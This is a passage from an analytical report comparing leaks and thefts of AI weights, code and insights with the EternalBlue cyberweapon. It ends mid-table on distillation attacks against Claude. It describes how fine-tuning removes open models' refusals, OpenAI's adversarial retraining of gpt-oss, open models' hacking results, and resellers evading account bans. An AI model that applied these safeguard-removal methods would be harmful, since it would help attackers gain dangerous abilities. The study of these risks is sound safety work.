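Khan had only a few customers, and they needed years of engineering to use what he sold them. The Shadow Brokers released finished software that anyone could download for free. To use EternalBlue, an attacker needed an ordinary computer and enough skill to attach a harmful program to it. There is no public evidence that the Shadow Brokers attacked anyone with EternalBlue themselves, and the worst damage came from other people who downloaded it.

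Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. A missile explodes once, whereas any number of people could use EternalBlue at the same time, so the comparison understates the danger in that respect. It also overstates it, because a free update protected a computer against EternalBlue, and nobody can disarm a stolen missile remotely.

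That update was 59 days old when WannaCry struck. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. It could not force them to, and nobody checked whether they had installed it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the update was available. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary updates.

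Some organisations had reasons to delay updating. Crosignani and colleagues note that many companies do not update regularly because they fear that the changes will interfere with other software. Some hospital scanners had Windows XP built in, an old version that Microsoft no longer supported and that hospital staff could not update themselves. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP three years after the government had told trusts to plan its replacement. Hospitals could still have protected these machines by disconnecting them from the rest of the network. Properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet, would also have kept WannaCry out.

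NotPetya began spreading 46 days after WannaCry, when some computers still lacked the update. Its second tool, Mimikatz, collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, and NotPetya used them to enter machines that had the update. A company that had updated nearly all its computers could therefore still lose most of them.

The Conversation argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, many more people would have had time to protect themselves. The NHS's record supports this, though judging by its Windows XP machines, some computers would probably have stayed vulnerable even after five years. The NSA would also have lost five years of intelligence by disclosing the flaw. An AI company would face a similar trade-off if it discovered a weakness in widely used encryption.

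### How much of the harm the leak added

The theft may have led Microsoft to fix the flaw in March 2017, since the NSA seems to have reported it only because it had lost control of its tools. Without the theft, the NSA would probably have gone on using EternalBlue, Buckeye would have kept its own tool, and every Windows user would have remained exposed to both. The fix was therefore a benefit of the leak that partly offsets the harm, and we would miss it if we asked who would still have suffered had the same events happened without the leak.

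Most of WannaCry's harm probably would not have happened without EternalBlue. WannaCry's makers could still have attacked hospitals with ordinary ransomware. In October 2016 such an attack forced a single trust in northern Lincolnshire to cancel 2,800 appointments, about a seventh of WannaCry's estimated total for all of England. WannaCry did less damage to the average trust, but it reached 80 of them. Criminals who spread ransomware by email have to trick their victims one at a time. To match WannaCry's speed without EternalBlue, its makers would have had to find a comparable flaw themselves, which few groups could do in 2017, though frontier models with weakened safeguards may since have made it easier.

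The leak's contribution to NotPetya's damage is harder to judge. According to the American charges, the same Russian unit had attacked Ukraine's power grid and finance ministry in 2015 and 2016, before EternalBlue was public. The unit broke into the accounting software without EternalBlue, and Mimikatz was already circulating among hackers. Some kind of attack on Ukrainian companies was therefore likely even without the leak. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the ease with which NotPetya spread between networks to EternalBlue, but there seems to be no public count of how many computers it reached through each tool, so the leak could account for a small part of the $10 billion or most of it.

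Earlier outbreaks show that attackers could do this much damage without the NSA's tools. Nine of the incidents on Johansmeyer's list cost more than NotPetya after adjusting for inflation. All nine happened between 2000 and 2008, and none is known to have involved stolen government tools. Many of the loss figures come from popular articles that give no method, so the dates are more reliable than the figures. Outbreaks on this scale had become rare by 2017. The list has only three incidents between 2009 and 2022, and two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, happened in 2017 and relied on the same leaked tool.

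## The Llama leak and tests of what open models can be made to do

AI model weights have also leaked to the public, with far less visible damage than EternalBlue caused. The best-known case is Llama, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, anyone could download it. That model is long obsolete, so newer open-weight models give a better idea of what a hostile actor could do with current weights. Researchers can download and alter them as a thief would.

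### Two early leaks

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, in several sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for a copy, and Meta decided case by case. A week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies people already had.

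In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They feared that criminals would use Llama for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Llama wrote a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which OpenAI's closed model, ChatGPT, refused to write. The senators suspected that Meta had not meaningfully assessed the risks before sharing the model. They conceded that researchers can do more with a full model than with a closed one, and that a market with only a few AI companies has its own dangers.

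Three months after the leak, the senators reported little misuse of Llama. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot it built from Llama, partly because the chatbot gave false and troubling answers. The letter's examples of serious abuse involved other models. Criminals had used ChatGPT for malware and financial fraud, and people had made pornographic fakes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer had published deliberately.

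The leak also had useful results. According to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, it gave developers around the world their first full access to a model in the same class as OpenAI's. *Runaway LLaMA*, an early commentary, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights freely while careful researchers would respect Meta's licence. Stanford's team, for instance, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. The commentary still concluded that openness did more good than harm.

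Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. The people who took the first model had a head start of about four and a half months on that release, though the leak may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2 so soon.

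A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. It carried a watermark, which might help the company trace a leak but could not stop anyone from running the model. Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral but did not demand that the model be removed. The company released a stronger model the following month.

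In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its network. Both companies also soon had better models, which limited their losses.

### Why safeguards do not bind the holder

A closed model's filters and monitoring are separate programs on the company's servers, so they do not come with a copy of the weights.

The model's refusals come with the weights, but they are a learned tendency. Safety training adjusts the weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely response to a dangerous request, but it removes little of what the model learned earlier about biology or software. Further training can adjust the weights again so that the model is more likely to answer than refuse, using that knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or motive to do this, so the main concern is highly motivated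 attackers. They may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts such a defence as successful if the altered model either still refuses or is no longer generally useful. By this standard, many defences weaken as the attacker keeps training the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more promising. Models trained without text on dual-use biology, which can be used for medicine or weapons, were just as capable in general and withstood up to 300 million tokens of hostile retraining. Developers who plan to publish weights have a strong reason to take such precautions. A company that expects to keep its weights secret may rely more on filters and monitoring, which would no longer apply once the weights were stolen.

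### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI's researchers tried to make the gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model as published, but a determined attacker would alter it first.

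The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. The attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch. Many possible thieves of a closed model would also fit this description.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

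They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on expert questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and gave it a web browser. They gave the cybersecurity version a command line, hacking software and 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text.

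Wallace and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss would add anything to what attackers already had by comparing it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its risk policy that a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

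Retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. At least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the published gpt-oss without a browser on most of the tests.

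The retraining did almost nothing to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused any of the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and no version scored higher than o3. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

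An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to remain unnoticed inside a live network.

The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding was one reason OpenAI decided to publish the weights.

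Retraining a model in this way is the most direct measure of what a hostile actor could do with it, because the testers do the same work the actor would. A developer can run the experiment on a model it intends to keep secret to learn, before any theft, what a thief would gain.

However, the result depends on the testers' skill and budget. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the model only simple tools. A state with better specialists and more money might get further. The tests could also overstate the danger, because they measure proxies for real harm, such as good answers about laboratory procedures, rather than the ability to build a working weapon.

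The comparison with other models has weaknesses too. The rival open models received no hostile retraining, so the study probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them, which made the test stricter for OpenAI. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers could use o3 only through servers that OpenAI could monitor, but anyone can download gpt-oss and use it unobserved.

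If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release adds little harm, but after ten releases the best open model may be far more dangerous than the first. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as the increase over earlier models.

### Stronger models in 2026

The reassuring cybersecurity result is now out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until the eleventh step, then stalled. A run cost about $46.

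These simulated networks had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. But unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals never lasted long. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hostile user of such a model may not need to retrain it.

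The research group Epoch AI tested a newer version, GLM-5.3, on a task that resembles part of the EternalBlue case. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the finished update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The model did this without human help in a controlled test, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Firefox has more than 200 million users.

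These attacks need one click from the victim, so they could not spread from computer to computer by themselves as WannaCry did. But the Firefox users in this scenario would have had no update to install, whereas Microsoft had released its update 59 days before WannaCry struck.

There is much less evidence of real misuse than of dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker can often download a model after someone else has removed its refusals. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a system built for hacking and designed to run on private machines, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025. Such products suggest demand, but they don't show how many attacks succeeded because of them.

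Nobody seems to have publicly traced a major fraud or attack to the leaked Llama weights, but this is only weak evidence that none took place. De Gregorio points out that the user of an open model can turn off watermarks and avoid any logging, which makes it hard to connect an attack with a particular model. OpenAI can search its records for criminals who use ChatGPT and report what it finds, but Meta has no such records for a copy of Llama on someone's own computer. Counts of known incidents will therefore overstate the misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

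### How far open models trail closed ones

A thief could have downloaded the best open model anyway, so the added harm of stealing a closed one depends on how much better it is and how long it stays better.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

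The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025.

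The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks in July 2026 but lagged far behind them in a British test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

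The gap also depends on the user's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that the overall gap is about 4.4 months. This figure applies to people who use the largest open models through a hosting company. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for running it. The best open model that fits on a single accelerator scored 23 points below the leading model, and the best one for a single server scored 10 points below. A criminal group that wants to work in private on its own machines may therefore be further behind than the 4.4-month estimate. It would face the same difficulty running stolen frontier weights.

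Suppose a group had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, the group would have gained nothing overall, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was equally capable and free. The theft might still have been valuable for hacking, where open models were further behind. If the group had stolen the newer Fable 5.2 instead, the added harm would have come from the things Fable 5.2 could do that Kimi could not, until an open model caught up.

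A state with better unpublished models of its own would gain less. The calculation covers only closed models that the public can use. Companies keep stronger ones to themselves, and a thief who took one of those would be further ahead. A gap of three months today also does not guarantee that open models will match today's best closed model three months from now.

Some commentators think the gap between open and closed models is already too small to matter. Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter in June that the debate over Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking skills, was moot because of the progress of open models. AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything equivalent. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*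 also think the gap gives defenders an advantage for now.

Events in 2026 support AISI's view, though they also show how little time defenders have. In April, GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. By October, GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Defenders therefore had about half a year to find and repair flaws. If someone had stolen GPT-5.5's weights in April, attackers could have had its abilities before defenders had begun most of that work.

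## Trade secrets, code and conversations taken from AI companies

Apart from the Llama and Mistral leaks, most publicly known losses from AI companies have been of documents, code and conversations. The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied descriptions of the company's AI supercomputers while setting up a business in China.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

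Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the first upload.

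The files described Google's hardware and software for training and running models. They covered its TPUs, the accelerators it designs for itself, and its GPU systems. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Google hoped some of the chip designs would make it less dependent on Nvidia and give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

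By about June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. The next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform of ten thousand "cards", or accelerators: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to The Wire China (2026), Ding pitched Zhisuan in Beijing in November 2023 at an event held by MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that an intern used his identification card while he was in China to make him appear to be in the office.

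In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that no evidence at the trial tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government or showed that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023, months after the uploads had ended, Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government".

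Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, and the defence for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it understated the seriousness of the crime. Federal guidelines for theft raise the range with the victim's financial loss, so a range this low suggests the court could identify little loss to Google. The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions restored, and Ding has appealed the others.

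On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a January 2023 law against foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

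Without hardware and staff, the files would have been worth very little to Zhisuan. Ten thousand accelerators would have cost about $250 million at a typical 2023 price of $25,000 each, and the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. To make its own chips from the TPU designs, Zhisuan would have needed a team of chip designers and access to an advanced factory. The coordinating software was probably more useful, since anyone who connects thousands of accelerators must solve similar problems, but Google had written it for its own machines. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, but there seems to be no public evidence that anyone used it to train a large one, so the theft gave Zhisuan no known head start.

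A company such as Huawei, which already designs accelerators and employs thousands of engineers, could have done more with the files. Its engineers could have compared Google's choices with their own and avoided some mistakes, much as Soviet physicists used the intelligence from Los Alamos. According to Courthouse News, Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets, and no public evidence contradicts him. But the files had been in his personal account since 2022, and a damage assessment would have to establish whether anyone else had seen them.

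Ding was still looking for investors, whereas Abdul Qadeer Khan had the support of Pakistan's government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but called it "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing.

### Break-ins and a hidden recorder at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, by which time many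 of the stolen details were probably out of date. Nobody has publicly connected them with another company's model.

In May 2026 attackers reached some of OpenAI's code repositories through a software supply chain attack, in which the intruder tampers with outside software that the target relies on. Stolen code can contain passwords and keys that programmers left in it by mistake. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain such a secret.

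The security firm Hacktron gained access to OpenAI in July 2026. If a security firm reports what it finds and keeps no copies, the intrusion does little harm and gives the company a chance to close the route before a thief uses it.

In the most recent case, the authorities arrested a Saudi member of OpenAI's product team on 8 October 2026. They accuse him of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room at the company's headquarters. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a camera, a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to using a device to intercept conversations, and a judge released him on a $1 million bond before a trial due in January.

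Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. But when arguing to keep him in custody, they told the court that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for the defendant's wife and son. There is no public account of what, if anything, the device recorded, so nobody outside the investigation can judge the damage.

Even a short recording can be valuable. An hour of speech contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of text. A terabyte of weights is almost 20 million times larger, which makes it much easier to notice when someone transfers it out of the company.

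### RAND's levels of protection for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly. Their definition covers ideas such as the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and ways to run a trained model more efficiently, but it excludes weights, raw data and public knowledge.

Weights are easier to contain than insights because a company can keep them on a limited number of servers. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights recommends allowing no copies on laptops from its second security level upwards, which removes many opportunities for theft. An insight may be in a program, a design document, a chat message and the heads of several researchers who need it to do their jobs. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

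The report lists 44 methods that a thief could use, of which 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- recording inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

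Ding's indictment serves as the example for former employees, although he copied the files while he still worked at Google.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each intended to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it and the corresponding protection for model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources | Examples of added measures |
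|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Formal compartments, software that detects leaks of sensitive files, monitoring of staff behaviour |
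| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, soundproofed and shielded rooms, travel limits |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

RAND says that a company at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but that at level 5, the top level, one could only "plausibly" claim that it stops most of them.

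A company may choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Many developers may already meet levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers work and might require government help.

The main defence from level 2 upwards is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. This division limits what one insider or one break-in can reveal. It also slows research, even if nobody ever tries to steal from the developer, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

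RAND's level 3 measures might have stopped Ding, since they include software that can detect or block transfers of sensitive files. It is less clear which level would address a hidden recorder. RAND counts a lone employee as a level 3 threat, but only at level 4 does it introduce the most direct measures against a recorder, which are banning outside devices in secure research areas and searching people as they leave those areas.

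The levels are based on expert judgement and have not been tested at a working company. Only one of the twenty experts in the study listed AI research as an area of expertise. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth their cost. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the need for measures such as soundproofing, which most of those with an intelligence background considered essential against states. The report does not estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do.

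### Whether insights are worth more than weights

Because insights improve every later model, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some are, in certain respects, more valuable strategically than any single model.

The report gives a figure that helps to test this argument. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a thief who stole methods *t* months ahead of its own could do as much training as if it had multiplied its accelerators by:

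2^(*t*/8)

Stealing methods 12 months ahead of its own would multiply a state's effective training compute by about 2.8, so a state with 100,000 accelerators could train as if it had 280,000. This estimate is generous, because a thief would get only some of the methods and need time to apply them.

A criminal group with 100 accelerators would get the same multiplier, but the equivalent of 280 accelerators is still far too few to train a frontier model. With stolen weights, the group might be able to run a frontier model on the hardware it already has, since Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for running Kimi K3. Insights are therefore worth more than weights mainly to states and companies that can train large models themselves. A group that cannot use an insight might still sell it.

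DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows that better methods can reduce the computing needed for training but still require substantial hardware. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing, partly because of its own innovations. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

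Raschka's comparison of open and closed models suggests that weights can lose their advantage within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers the same thing or finds something better. The two assets overlap because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

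One of the report's examples may overstate the value of insights. In it, an adversary learns about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, before researchers publish it. The adversary could then have made every later language model more useful. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core method in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made it famous, and few companies took advantage of it in that time. Google published the transformer in the same year, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

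In both cases the idea was freely available, but it was hard to recognise how well it would work at a large scale. A thief today might therefore gain most from a developer's records of expensive experiments, including failed ones. These records take up more space than a single idea, so a company is more likely to notice someone copying them.

Insights also spread lawfully, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing researchers can use their general skills and experience, but cannot lawfully take documents or disclose trade secrets. The boundary between general skills and trade secrets is often unclear, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that some of what they know is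 secret.

Stealing insights does less added harm because people can lawfully take their experience to other companies. Zhisuan advertised its experience with Google's platform, and after more than four years at Google, Ding could have legally taken much of that experience to China. The files added exact details that he could not have remembered. Stolen documents may save only a few months for a company that can hire from the leading laboratories. They would save more time for a state that has plenty of accelerators but cannot recruit people who have trained frontier models.

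## Taking a model's abilities without taking the model

A company can profit from a rival's AI model without obtaining its weights, code or documents. One way is distillation, which means training its own model on large numbers of the rival model's answers. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused many of China's best-known AI developers of doing this through false accounts. That April, a handful of people got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, and used it for about two weeks. Neither case involved a copy of the weights, so the developer could cut off access once it found out.

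### How a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation needs a strong model, the "teacher", and a "student". The student's developer writes or collects questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running any code the teacher wrote. The student then trains on the rest as it did on ordinary text, by predicting one token at a time. The training reduces this quantity:

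loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token, given the question and the preceding tokens. A token the student gave a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90 per cent chance adds 0.1. After training on many examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

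An outsider who distils a model gets only a partial copy. A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, whereas an outside customer usually sees only the token the teacher output. Companies also hide most of the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. And the student learns little about subjects the customer's prompts didn't cover.

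The student also has to be a capable model before distillation starts. If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens of useful text, 16 million exchanges supply 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion that a large model might be trained on. The student's developer still needs accelerators and data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

Research on smaller models gives some idea of what distillation can add after that. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had mostly learned its style and had improved little on subjects that the training answers did not cover.

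DeepSeek got a much better result in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length. It trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's full reasoning. The student solved 73 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 80 per cent for R1 and 47 per cent for a model of the student's size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. This may be why the companies accused in 2026 tried so hard to get at hidden reasoning.

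A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks that the student attempts or grading the attempts, without supplying answers to copy.

### Anthropic's count of the queries

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the developers used resellers because the company does not sell access to Claude in China. The resellers spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

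MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. It wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot sought similar skills, along with data analysis, image understanding and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

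DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning step by step and to grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards. It also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that censors would allow.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these links but did not publish its logs, so outsiders cannot check them.

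By September the count had grown more than tenfold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.AI).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
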